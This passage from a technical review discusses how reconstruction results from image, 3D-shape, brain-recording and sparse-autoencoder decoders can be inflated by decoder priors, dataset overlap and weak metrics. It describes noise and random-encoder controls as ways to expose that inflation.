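Some details need a further check because the decoder can infer them from others. If the latent holds only "penguin", every sample may show ice, because penguins and ice usually occur together. The latent then carries information about the ice only through that correlation, and the decoder would draw ice around a penguin in a car park too. One can test for this by changing the detail in the input and encoding the result. Bordes and colleagues enlarged a photograph, shifted it vertically or removed its colour. The samples followed the changes in size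 and colour but not the vertical shift, so the encoder must have passed on the size and colour of that photograph, however typical they were.

The test also assumes that the decoder samples the full range of images consistent with the latent. Some decoders produce too little variety, because of how they were trained or because a user has applied a technique that favours typical images. If a decoder always gives a dog a red collar when the latent contains no information about collars, the collar seems to come from the latent. Comparing reconstructions from many latents can expose this if all the dogs have red collars, but it helps less if the collar the decoder adds depends on the breed.

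Variation can also mislead, because a decoder may fail to use information that the latent holds. Bordes and colleagues gave a decoder trained on ImageNet the vectors of street maps in which each type of object has one flat colour, and it reconstructed the maps poorly. They then kept the encoder, which had also been trained only on ImageNet, and trained a new decoder on street maps. The new decoder reproduced the maps almost exactly, so the first decoder had caused the poor reconstructions. Part of the improvement could come from what the new decoder had learned about how streets look in general, but that wouldn't be enough to reproduce the arrangement of a particular street.

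Encoding the samples again gives a better idea of whether the details that vary between them are missing from the latent. If two images with different backgrounds have the same vector, no decoder could tell the backgrounds apart from that vector. Bordes and colleagues encoded their samples and checked where the original photograph ranked among 50,000 candidates by closeness to each encoded sample. The average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for the self-supervised encoders, where 1 means the original was closest, and 5.65 for the network trained with labels.

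Ranking first among 50,000 images requires a match to roughly 16 bits of precision, which still leaves room for small differences that encode the background. The network trained with labels matched less closely, so its varying backgrounds are weaker evidence. Some of that variation may arise because the decoder missed the target vector. However, Bordes and colleagues suggest that the ranks are poorer because training with labels draws images of the same class together, so a small error in the vector is enough to change which image is nearest.

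### When looking up a shape beats rebuilding it

A decoder prior can also consist of whole remembered objects. In single-view 3D reconstruction, a network receives one photograph of an object and outputs its full shape, including the sides the camera couldn't see. In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019) asked whether such networks work out the geometry of the particular object or mainly recognise what kind of object it is.

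"What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?" compares three leading networks with two methods that can't construct a new shape for a photograph. The clustering baseline sorts the training shapes into 500 groups and computes an average shape for each. A classifier then assigns the photograph to a group and returns that group's average, so the photograph contributes at most log₂ 500 bits, or just under 9. The retrieval baseline finds a training shape that seems to fit the photograph and returns it unchanged. Even in a library of 50,000 shapes, identifying the chosen one would take fewer than 16 bits.

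Tatarchenko and colleagues tested all five methods on ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models in 55 classes. The main score was intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and true shapes share divided by the volume they cover together. On one motorcycle, the networks AtlasNet, OGN and Matryoshka scored 0.38, 0.46 and 0.47, while clustering scored 0.46 and retrieval 0.57. Across the dataset, retrieval had the highest mean and median IoU and did best in 30 of the 55 classes. Clustering beat two of the three networks.

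A typical shape does well on this test partly because ShapeNet orients all objects of a class the same way. A car's wheels and roof are in about the same places each time, so a method that recognises a car has most of the volume right. The training shapes also include close relatives of most test shapes. Tatarchenko and colleagues picked the training shape with the highest IoU for each test object, which requires knowing the correct shape. The result was far better than any network's, with an IoU of 0.76 for the motorcycle.

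IoU can be high even when the surface is wrong, because it counts the inside of a solid object as much as its surface. If the true object is a box and the prediction has the same centre but is 5% shorter in each direction, the IoU is 0.95³, or 86%, even though every face is in the wrong place. Most scores in this study were much lower, and half of the retrieved shapes had an IoU below 0.43. Tatarchenko and colleagues show that a prediction can score 0.59 and still be a clearly different car. The retrieved shapes often looked better than the networks' shapes because they had fine details, but those details came from a different object.

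Tatarchenko and colleagues concluded that the networks were mainly recognising objects. For most classes, a statistical test found no significant difference between the networks' scores and the baselines'. The scores therefore gave no evidence that the networks did more than recognise objects. The methods may still work differently, because different shapes can have the same IoU and a test can miss a real difference.

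The networks fared better in a stricter test. Tatarchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison with shapes oriented as the camera saw them, and scored the surface instead of the volume. Their F-score combines the share of the predicted surface that lies close to the true surface with the share of the true surface that lies close to the prediction. Close means within 1% of the width of the whole volume, so the shrunken box would score zero if it nearly filled that volume. The table gives the scores for four classes. The last column uses the training shape with the highest IoU.

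| Class | AtlasNet | OGN | Matryoshka | Retrieval | Best training shape by IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Car | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Chair | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Table | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

In each of these classes, at least one network did better than retrieval. For chairs, two networks even beat the best training shape, which they could hardly have done by returning whole chairs from memory. That comparison isn't conclusive, because the best training shape was chosen by IoU, and one chosen by F-score might have done better. Retrieval was also harder than before because every view of an object had to be treated as a separate shape. Still, the networks that looked like recognisers under one score showed some sign of reconstruction under another, though all the scores were low.

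Tatarchenko and colleagues recommended both changes for future evaluations, but they left the similarity between training and test shapes unsolved. *Detail Preserved Point Cloud Completion via Separated Feature Aggregation* (2020) applied their retrieval baseline to a related problem, completing a shape from a partial set of surface points. Retrieval reached an average F-score of 0.44, while two neural networks reached 0.65 and 0.62, so the networks were clearly doing more than looking up a shape. But this doesn't settle the question for single photographs, because the networks' input already contains part of the object's geometry, which makes the task easier.

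### Decoded pictures as evidence

Researchers still use decoded pictures to show what a latent contains. A recent example comes from robot planning, where world models predict how a scene will change using latents instead of pixels. Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) introduced one such model, LAGO, in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* and compared it with several others. To judge whether the latents of two of those models captured enough about a scene, they froze the encoders, trained a small decoder on the latents, and printed its pictures beside the true image.

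For each environment, the pictures show reconstructions of one image from outside the training set at several stages of the decoder's training, and they become more accurate over time. The encoder was frozen, so the image's latent stayed the same and all of the improvement came from the decoder. The decoder was learning both what such scenes usually look like and how to decode the latent, and the pictures alone don't show how much each contributed.

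A baseline decoder of the same design, trained for equally long with a constant in place of the latent, would separate the latent's contribution from the decoder's. In TwoRoom, a simulated environment, a dot has to travel between two rooms through a doorway. A decoder without a latent could learn to draw the rooms, but it would have no information about where the dot was. The comparison should therefore score the dot's position over many images, because the rooms take up most of the picture and would dominate an average over pixels. In Kingdom, another environment, the characters, obstacles and water change places in every episode, so even without this baseline, an accurate picture is stronger evidence that the information came from the latent.

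Shuffling the latents would be informative here too, as long as one checks where the dot appears as well as how far the score falls. If the decoder takes the position from the latent, the dot should appear where it was in the image that supplied the latent. A damaged or unfamiliar input might also lower the score, but would be unlikely to move the dot to exactly that place.

A latent that passes these tests may still be of little use for planning. LeWM, one of the decoded models, guided the dot to its target in 20% of trials at the shortest distance in TwoRoom and in none at longer distances, although its decoded pictures became more accurate during training. The failures could come from how the model predicts future latents or how the planner uses them, and a reconstruction of the present scene would not reveal either problem.

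Barbeau and colleagues also decoded the intermediate goals that LAGO predicts from a written instruction and got a smooth sequence of plausible scenes. A decoder with a strong prior could draw a plausible scene from an inaccurate latent, so a separate test without pictures is more persuasive. They gave a version of LAGO reworded instructions for simulated household tasks and compared the latent it predicted for the finished task with about nine real candidates from the same setting. The nearest candidate was the right one for 79.2% of the rewordings, versus about 12% for guessing.

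## Pictures and sentences reconstructed from brain recordings

A decoder for brain recordings usually has two parts. A translator, often a linear regression, predicts a latent from the recording, and a pretrained generator turns that latent into a picture, a sentence or speech. The recordings are noisy, and they are scarce because collecting them requires people to spend hours in a scanner or wearing electrodes. But the generator was trained on a vast collection of images or text.

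The generator and the translator can therefore both add content that isn't in the recording. The generator fills in details, as other image decoders do. The translator learns which latents were common in its training data and can predict one of those even when the recording contains almost no information.

A realistic picture used to be reasonable evidence that a decoder had worked. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) use Bayes' rule to explain why it no longer is. Suppose one reconstruction in ten is accurate and every accurate one looks realistic. If 12% of outputs look realistic, then 83% of the realistic ones are accurate. If a better generator makes 95% of outputs look realistic, that share falls to about 11%, although the decoder is as accurate as before.

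### Forty kinds of photograph

Shirakawa and colleagues examined two methods that use text-to-image diffusion models: StableDiffusionReconstruction, by Takagi and Nishimoto, and Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both predict features of CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared space. They compared these with iCNN, an older method from their own laboratory that predicts the features of an image-recognition network and turns them into a picture by feature inversion.

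The results for the two newer methods had come from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains fMRI scans of eight people looking at photographs. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow and gives one number for each voxel, a small block of tissue. Researchers usually train on about 30,000 scans per person and test on 1,000 photographs that all eight people saw, and *Neurons++* (2026) still does this.

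On NSD, Brain-Diffuser's pictures matched most of the layout and subject matter of the originals. Shirakawa and colleagues then trained the methods on Deeprecon, whose test photographs come from categories absent from the training set. According to *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025), Deeprecon has 1,200 training photographs from 150 categories, and its test set has 50 photographs and 40 artificial shapes. The two diffusion methods still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the originals much less. Even for simple geometric shapes, they produced realistic pictures that looked quite different. iCNN's output stayed faithful to the originals on both datasets.

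Deeprecon has only about 8,000 scans per person, so a lack of training data could explain part of the failure. iCNN worked with the same data, but its developers had collected Deeprecon to test it, so the comparison may favor iCNN. Another experiment avoids both problems by using only NSD data.

When Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP features of NSD's captions, they found about 40 clusters. A single word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis", could describe the images in each cluster, and the test images fell into the same clusters as the training images. Many test images also closely resembled a training image, with the same subject and a similar layout.

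They then removed one cluster at a time from the training data and tested whether the translator could still place that cluster's test images correctly. For many clusters it never did, although chance accuracy was 2.5%. A control trained on the same number of images, with the cluster included, did much better, so the missing category must have caused the drop.

Even with every category present in training, the predictions did not identify the particular photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues compared each predicted set of CLIP features with those of the true test image and 8,859 training images, and the test image was almost never the closest match. The test is severe because the translator builds its predictions from training latents, so the predictions naturally lie near training images. But the features that iCNN uses did moderately well on the same test.

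### Why the translator repeats its training data

The mathematics of ridge regression, a standard form of linear translator, shows how this happens. For a new scan, the predicted latent is

ŷ = Σ mᵢ yᵢ,

where the yᵢ are the latents of the training images and the weights mᵢ depend on the scan. Whatever the scan contains, the prediction is a weighted sum of latents from training.

Suppose a latent had three numbers, one each for animals, vehicles and food, and the training images showed only giraffes and aeroplanes. The food number would be zero in every training latent and therefore in every prediction, even for someone looking at a pizza. Shirakawa and colleagues call this restriction output dimension collapse. It is hard to see in the reconstruction because the generator still turns the latent into a detailed picture.

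More scans of giraffes would not help. In simulations with a fixed amount of data, the translator could recognise new clusters only if it had trained on enough different ones. The number of clusters it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of latent dimensions, so the training set has to vary along every dimension but does not have to include every kind of image. Nonlinear translators can collapse in the same way. One possible remedy is a sparse translator, which predicts each number in the latent from its own selection of voxels. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* examines when such a translator can predict new kinds of image.

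### Choosing the right image from two

Many studies report pairwise identification, which is how often a prediction is closer to the true image than to another image from the test set. Guessing gives 50%. Shirakawa and colleagues show that a decoder can score far above this using only the image's category.

Suppose the test set has k equally common categories. If the other image belongs to the same category as the true one, the decoder can only guess. If it belongs to a different category, the decoder chooses correctly with probability q. For a large test set, the expected score is

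accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q.

With 40 categories, the other image comes from a different category 39 times out of 40. A decoder that always recognises the category (q = 1) gets all of those right and half of the rest, so it scores 98.75%. The table shows what such a decoder would achieve on 1,000 test images. The last column gives its chance of picking the true image from all 1,000 by guessing within the correct category.

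| Categories the decoder can tell apart | Information about the image | Right image from two | Right image from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 bit | 75% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 95% | 1% |
| 40 | 5.3 bits | 98.8% | 4% |
| Every image is distinct | 10 bits | 100% | 100% |

A decoder that recovers only which of 40 categories an image belongs to has about half of the information needed to identify the image, but its pairwise score is almost perfect. Choosing the alternative from the same category would make the test more informative, because the category alone would then give a score of only 50%.

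The score can exceed 50% even when the decoder gets the category wrong, as it often did in the experiment with missing clusters. If a scan of someone looking at skiers produced the features of a snowboarder, those features would still be closer to those of skiers than to those of a pizza. *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (2025) still reports pairwise scores on NSD, alongside other measures.

### The best of five pictures

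Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test image and showed the one most similar to the original. Choosing it requires the original, so the choice can add as much as log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information that did not come from the brain.

Shirakawa and colleagues took the test scans and shuffled each voxel's values separately across the test images, which left patterns unrelated to any image. They then generated five pictures from each shuffled pattern, kept the best, and still obtained convincing matches.

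A rough calculation makes this less surprising. If there are 40 equally common categories, a picture from a random category matches the original's category 2.5% of the time. The chance that at least one of five matches is 1 − (39/40)⁵, or 11.9%. In a test set of 1,000 images, about 119 would have at least one picture in the right category, more than enough to fill a figure.

Brain-Diffuser did not select its pictures this way, so this criticism does not apply to it. Shirakawa and colleagues also credit a later report with a fairer procedure, which was to generate five pictures and show three at random. They conclude that the two methods mostly classify a scan into a known category and then invent a picture of that category. This finding covers two methods and one person from each dataset, so it may not hold for every decoder tested on NSD. Some newer work, such as *Towards Interpretable Visual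 Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025), uses both NSD and Deeprecon.

Changing the split between training and test scans may still leave some overlap, because NSD's photographs come from a public collection that CLIP and the diffusion models were probably trained on. If so, a latent would need fewer bits to specify the right picture, as with memorised text.

The problem is harder for images that people only imagine, because there may be no original to compare with. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct them. In published results for five decoders, people matched reconstructions to the right image less often for imagined pictures than for seen ones, by 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points. Zhang, Liang and Zhou propose measuring how much a score depends on the recording by comparing it with scores from uninformative signals, including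 a baseline within the same category. That baseline would show whether the recording adds anything beyond the category, but nobody has yet validated the measure on independent data.

### Sentences decoded from noise

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups have trained models to convert EEG recorded during silent reading into the text being read. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much these models use the EEG by replacing it with random numbers.

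The recordings came from ZuCo, a dataset of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The model, originally by Wang and Ji, has an encoder that processes the EEG features for each word. The encoder's output goes to BART, a pretrained language model, which generates the sentence. Jo and colleagues also tried the language models Pegasus and T5. They trained each model on either EEG or noise and tested it on both.

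The table gives BLEU-1, the version of BLEU that counts only single words, as a percentage. "With help" means the decoder received the correct earlier words during the test.

| Language model | Trained and tested on EEG | Trained on EEG, tested on noise | Trained on noise, tested on EEG | Trained and tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 13.69 | 13.87 | 14.05 | 14.22 |
| BART, with help | 39.31 | 39.34 | 39.67 | 39.69 |
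| Pegasus | 8.47 | 8.58 | 9.12 | 9.06 |
| Pegasus, with help | 38.18 | 38.30 | 39.10 | 39.17 |
| T5 | 16.64 | 15.42 | 15.95 | 15.54 |
| T5, with help | 43.50 | 43.53 | 43.47 | 43.63 |

Supplying the correct earlier words multiplied the scores by 2.6 to 4.5, while replacing EEG with noise barely changed them. For one film review, BART produced the same words whether it was trained and tested on EEG or on noise, as long as it was given the correct earlier words. Without them, the EEG version wrote that a man had been elected to the House of Representatives in 1946, and the noise version wrote that he had a degree from the University of Virginia. Outputs produced without the correct earlier words often began with "He was", whatever the original text.

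The fairer baseline without a latent is the model both trained and tested on noise. T5 trained and tested on EEG beat this baseline by 1.1 points, and by 0.5 points on a second set of reading tasks. These margins may reflect a small contribution from the EEG signal, but each is a single result with no measure of variation, and the results for BART and Pegasus give little support for this reading.

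One of Jo's co-authors, Yiqun Duan, led the development of DeWave, another EEG-to-text model whose published scores relied on correct earlier words. The DeWave team described this in its original paper as turning decoding into word-by-word classification. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran the noise control on eight models, including DeWave, in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*. On ZuCo, DeWave scored 14.36 with EEG and 14.42 with noise without the correct earlier words, and 41.25 and 41.62 when given them. They found no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise for any model.

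These results show that the models did not use the EEG, but EEG could still contain information about language. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does, and that this information is hard to learn from ZuCo because EEG signals drift from day to day and no participant reads the same sentence repeatedly over several sessions. They collected a new dataset, COFETT, in which people read sentences and silently recalled them, with each sentence repeated 4 or 16 times over several days. Their models predict an embedding of the sentence instead of its words. The correlation between predicted and true embeddings was 0.09 to 0.17 when the models received real EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 when they received noise.

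This would be evidence of a usable signal, but the noise scores need checking. Each of the eight models has the same published noise correlation on COFETT as on ZuCo, which is very unlikely if the team ran the control separately on each dataset. The training and test recordings also come from different sessions that share the same sentences, so a model might succeed by recognising a known sentence. Zhang and colleagues found that whether two recordings were of the same sentence had only a small effect on how similar they were, after accounting for the person and the day.

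### Speech from implanted electrodes

Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal. In *Decoding the decoder*, Olak, Boccato and Ferrante (2026) used recordings from a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) who could no longer speak intelligibly. Over 24 days, the participant tried to say 12,100 sentences while electrodes recorded from a brain area that controls speech. Their model predicts phonemes (the sounds that make up words) and written words, and its word decoder has the same design as BART's.

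To see whether BART's pretraining on text explained the results, Olak and colleagues started this decoder from random weights and trained it only on the brain recordings and their sentences. Its word error rate was 25.8%, compared with 25.2% and 25.6% for two pretrained versions. The phoneme error rates were also nearly equal, at 14.2%, 14.6% and 14.3%. All these rates are averages over five training runs.

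Pretraining therefore contributed little. The randomly initialized decoder still had a prior, because it learned from about 8,800 training sentences and used BART's existing list of word pieces. Starting from random weights also doesn't remove the signal, so a version trained on noise would show how much those sentences alone can contribute.

Most of the content in the implanted-electrode model's sentences probably came from the brain, judging by the number and kind of errors. Its word error rate was far lower than those of Jo's unaided EEG models, which ranged from 98% to 112% (extra words can push the rate above 100%). The two tests used different texts, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The implanted-electrode model also tended to confuse words that sound alike, such as "way" and "why" or "fifty" and "fifteen". A decoder that relied mainly on its prior would more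 often produce a fluent sentence about something else.

Other speech systems rely much more on the language model. DCoND-LIFT, an earlier system tested on the same data, has a phoneme error rate of 15.3%, slightly worse than the 14.3% of Olak and colleagues' main model. But its word error rate is only 5.8%, because language models heavily correct its output. For this reason, Olak and colleagues recommend reporting phoneme errors as well as word errors.

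Such corrections can be legitimate. If the signal narrows a word down to "way" or "why", knowledge of English can often settle the choice. Olak and colleagues reduced the word error rate from 25.6% to 19.4% by having their model propose many sentences and selecting among them. The best selection used both a language model's score and each sentence's agreement with the decoded phonemes; the language model's score alone was not enough. Corrections are riskier for unusual names and phrases, where the most plausible sentence may not be what the person meant.

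### Clear speech, uncertain words

In *MindVoice*, Bao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately use pretrained models to fill gaps in the brain signal. MindVoice reconstructs speech that people heard while researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. One part predicts the words with the help of a speech-recognition model, another predicts the voice, and a text-to-speech model produces the audio.

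Bao and colleagues tested the trained system with random noise in place of MEG. The table also includes FESDE, an earlier method they adapted to the same recordings. Higher scores are better, and an unrelated sentence would get about 0 on the language model score for meaning.

| What the score measures | MindVoice with MEG | MindVoice with noise | FESDE with MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the transcribed words | 0.441 | 0.110 | 0.219 |
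| Similarity of speech content | 0.829 | 0.243 | 0.532 |
| Similarity of voice | 0.777 | 0.319 | 0.331 |
| Sound quality, predicted by a model | 4.35 | 3.98 | 1.41 |

Sound quality hardly depends on the brain signal. MindVoice sounds far better when given noise than FESDE does with real MEG, because the text-to-speech model produces clear speech whatever words it receives. The other three scores fall sharply with noise, so they depend on the input. MindVoice therefore passes a control that the ZuCo models failed.

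The drop probably overstates how much MEG contributes. The system had not been trained on pure noise, and it produced a few fixed phrases when given noise. A version trained on noise could have learned the typical sentences and voices in the stories, which might raise the baseline. A shuffled-latent test, using MEG recordings of other sentences, would be another useful check.

Overlap between training and test data can inflate scores here too. Participants heard the same stories, so a random split can put recordings of one sentence in both sets. When Bao and colleagues kept every sentence entirely in one set, the score for meaning fell from 0.441 to 0.324 with MEG and from 0.379 to 0.120 with EEG, where FESDE scored 0.103. They ran the noise control only on the random split, so it does not show how much MEG helps with new sentences. *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text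 Decoding* (2025) found that similar overlap had inflated the results of models that decode text from fMRI and EEG.

Bao and colleagues warn that most of their reconstructions differ substantially in meaning from the original and that the pretrained models can invent content. In their EEG examples, the method reproduced a 19-word sentence from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* with one word changed, but turned Alice's wish that her cat Dinah were with her into "Thank you very much."

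## Random encoders and random dictionaries as controls

A random-encoder control replaces the encoder with an untrained one of the same shape but keeps the real input, unlike the noise tests on brain decoders, which replaced it. The experimenter then trains a new decoder, because the old one was trained only on the trained encoder's latents. The difference between the reconstruction scores with the trained and untrained encoders measures what training the encoder added, for that kind of decoder.

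A decoder might score 60% without a latent, 90% with latents from a random encoder and 92% with latents from the trained one. The trained latents raise the score by 32 points, but training the encoder accounts for only two of them. The other 30 reflect the architecture, the data and the decoder's ability to decode a random code. So a random encoder scoring almost as well as a trained one is not evidence that the latent carries no information.

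Random encoders often do well because random projections preserve much of their input. If an input consists of d independent numbers with equal variance, and an encoder outputs k random weighted sums of them, with k smaller than d, the best linear decoder recovers a share k/d of the variance. For example, 20 sums of 100 numbers give an R² of 0.2, and no trained linear encoder with 20 outputs can do better on such data. With 100 sums, the decoder can recover the input exactly. Training helps when the input varies more in some directions than in others. If 20 directions hold 90% of the variance, an encoder trained for reconstruction can keep those 20, while random sums mix them with the rest.

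### What a layer preserves of its own input

Spiridonov and colleagues applied this control to nine image-recognition networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to every small patch of its input. For each layer, the team trained a linear decoder to reconstruct a patch from the filters' outputs at that location, and measured R² on patches from new images. The decoder inverts only one layer, so it can't fill gaps based on what whole photographs usually look like.

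The experiment compared trained filters, random filters, and filters trained together with the decoder for reconstruction. Only the layer under study changed, so the random filters still received patches produced by earlier, trained layers.

Among layers with filters wider than one pixel, R² fell from close to 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last in seven of the nine networks. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer.

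Effective compression predicted R² more consistently than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues defined it as the number of directions that hold 98% of the variance in a layer's patches, divided by the layer's number of outputs. Four layers of ResNet50 each turn 1,152 numbers into 128, but their effective compression is 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and their R² values are 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The layer whose patches vary in the fewest directions is the easiest to invert. The rank correlation between effective compression and R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across networks. The correlation between depth and R² was −0.97 in VGG16, but only −0.28 in ResNet50 and −0.18 in MobileNetV2, where different types of layer alternate.

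Trained filters usually preserved slightly less than random ones. When four further networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 or 100 classes) are included, the average difference in R² (trained minus random) ranged from −0.103 to +0.039 and was negative in 10 of 13 networks. This is unsurprising, since training a network to classify images does not reward preserving a layer's input.

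The difference in R² between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks came from the patches the layers received, not from filters trained on fewer classes preserving more. In the last layer of VGG16, R² was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. Averaged over layers, the gap between the two datasets was almost the same for trained filters (0.124) as for random ones (0.123).

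### Copying one property at a time

Random filters differ from trained ones in many ways. To separate these differences, Spiridonov and colleagues copied individual properties of the trained filters onto random ones. Two of these properties come from factorising the weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The singular vectors in U and V set the layer's output and input directions, and the singular values in Σ set how strongly the layer amplifies the input along each direction.

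| Property copied onto random filters | Usual effect on R² | Networks with this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | Higher | 11 of 13 |
| Singular values | Lower | 13 of 13 |
| How often each output is active | Lower | 13 of 13 |
| Scale and shift of the normalisation step | Lower | 9 of 10 |

These effects can cancel each other out. In ResNet50, the R² of trained and random filters differs by only 0.003 on average, even though copying the singular vectors raises R² by 0.035 and copying either the singular values or the activity levels lowers it by about 0.02. Finding no difference with a random-encoder control therefore doesn't show that training left the encoder unchanged.

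No single property explained the gap between trained and random filters in every network. In five of the nine ImageNet networks, one property removed at least half of the squared gap. However, the team tried up to eight properties per network, so some of these results may be due to chance.

### When the better score has less information

Spiridonov and colleagues tested how closely R² tracks the information an encoder retains. They used black-and-white patches of nine pixels, for which they could calculate the information exactly after adding noise to the encoder's outputs. Across many encoders, the rank correlation between R² and the information retained was 0.85 with a linear decoder, 0.90 with a small neural network added and 0.97 with the best possible decoder.

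R² can correlate strongly with information across many encoders and still often rank a particular pair wrongly. When one encoder had been trained on a classification task and the other was random, the encoder with the higher R² also retained more information in 67.8% of pairs with the linear decoder, 76.6% with the neural network and 90.1% with the best possible decoder, compared with 50% for guessing. When the trained encoder had instead learned to reconstruct, this figure was above 97% for all three decoders.

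The main study compared classification-trained filters with random ones, mostly through a linear decoder, which is the least reliable combination in this test. A much larger decoder changed the sign of the R² gap in only 2 of 20 cases, so the R² comparison is fairly stable, but it isn't a dependable guide to which filters retain more information. Spiridonov and colleagues also treat effects below about 0.01 as too small to distinguish from the effect of the choice of decoder, and the average gap is smaller than that in four of the nine ImageNet networks.

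### Rebuilding an activation from a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same problem inside language models. An SAE rebuilds an activation x from a few directions dⱼ in a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ.

The encoder computes the coefficients zⱼ, most of which are zero, and the decoder consists of the directions and a constant b. Training minimises the squared error while penalising or limiting the number of nonzero coefficients. Researchers hope each direction will correspond to one concept the language model uses, such as legal terminology.

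One measure of an SAE's reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained. Another, called loss recovered, puts the reconstruction back into the language model and measures the damage to its next-token predictions:

loss recovered = (L_ref − L_SAE) / (L_ref − L_original).

Here L_original is the model's loss with the original activation, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_ref is its loss with an uninformative replacement. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) use zeros as the replacement in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The average activation is another option, and the choice can change the score a lot.

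Suppose the loss is 3 nats with the original activation, 3.4 with the reconstruction, 5 with the average activation and 11 with zeros. The SAE recovers (11 − 3.4)/(11 − 3) = 95% of the loss measured against zeros, but only (5 − 3.4)/(5 − 3) = 80% measured against the average. An SAE that always output the average activation would still recover 75% measured against zeros, even though its output would carry no information. The average is the fairer reference here, and it is also the one used to calculate the fraction of variance explained.

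### Dictionaries with random parts

Neither measure shows whether the dictionary contains the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic activations of 100 numbers, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When all directions were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance. One of these three, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions (a match required a cosine similarity above 0.8). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them.

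Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions much more common than others, as in real language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has found the directions.

Nobody knows the true directions for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part stayed random. They used 2,304-dimensional activations from a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 directions, with about 160 active at a time. The table gives results for BatchTopK.

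| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Finding a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random starting values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions, trained encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder weights, trained directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The third column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single coefficient to recognise, for example, the sentiment of a review (guessing would score 0.5). The fourth column gives a score for changing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there.

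Random directions can do this well partly because the encoder still chooses among them. Picking 160 directions out of 73,728 can convey up to about 1,640 bits, not counting the size of the coefficients. With so many directions, some will also match a given concept by chance.

The results of Korznikov and colleagues support a weaker claim than the one they make, which is that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. No single baseline was best at both finding concepts and editing facts. In significance tests covering three layers of two language models, the fully trained SAE was better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for finding concepts and 20 of 30 for editing facts. The editing score is also a weak test in some layers, such as a later layer of Gemma where every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

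The second version in the table also leaves considerable room for learning. It requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value, which still allows a component of length 0.6 in any new direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept would be a strong match. Raising the minimum to 0.95, which still allows a new component of length 0.31, reduced the variance explained to 0.691 but barely changed the score for finding concepts, which was 0.637.

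The best baseline still came within 3.0–7.9% of the fully trained SAE when the classifier used five coefficients instead of one, which addresses the objection that an SAE may represent a concept through several directions together. Korznikov and colleagues add that researchers usually label and edit directions one at a time, so it matters whether single directions are meaningful. They present the results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs.

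### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

All these baselines used activations from a trained language model. If Gemma already separates positive from negative reviews, even a random dictionary may contain a direction that picks up the difference. Heap and colleagues removed the trained model's contribution by training ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights.

The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some random versions had the weights from before training, while others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For each SAE, the team sampled 100 latents (the coefficients zⱼ). A language model read text that activated each latent, described the latent, and then used the description to judge whether highlighted words activated it.

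In the larger models, these scores were similar whether the underlying model was trained or random. They fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues, as a further control, gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. Descriptions of a random model can therefore be accurate because the model still receives consistent information about words. If an SAE latent responds only to the word "Tuesday", the description "mentions of Tuesday" is correct but doesn't show what the model learned.

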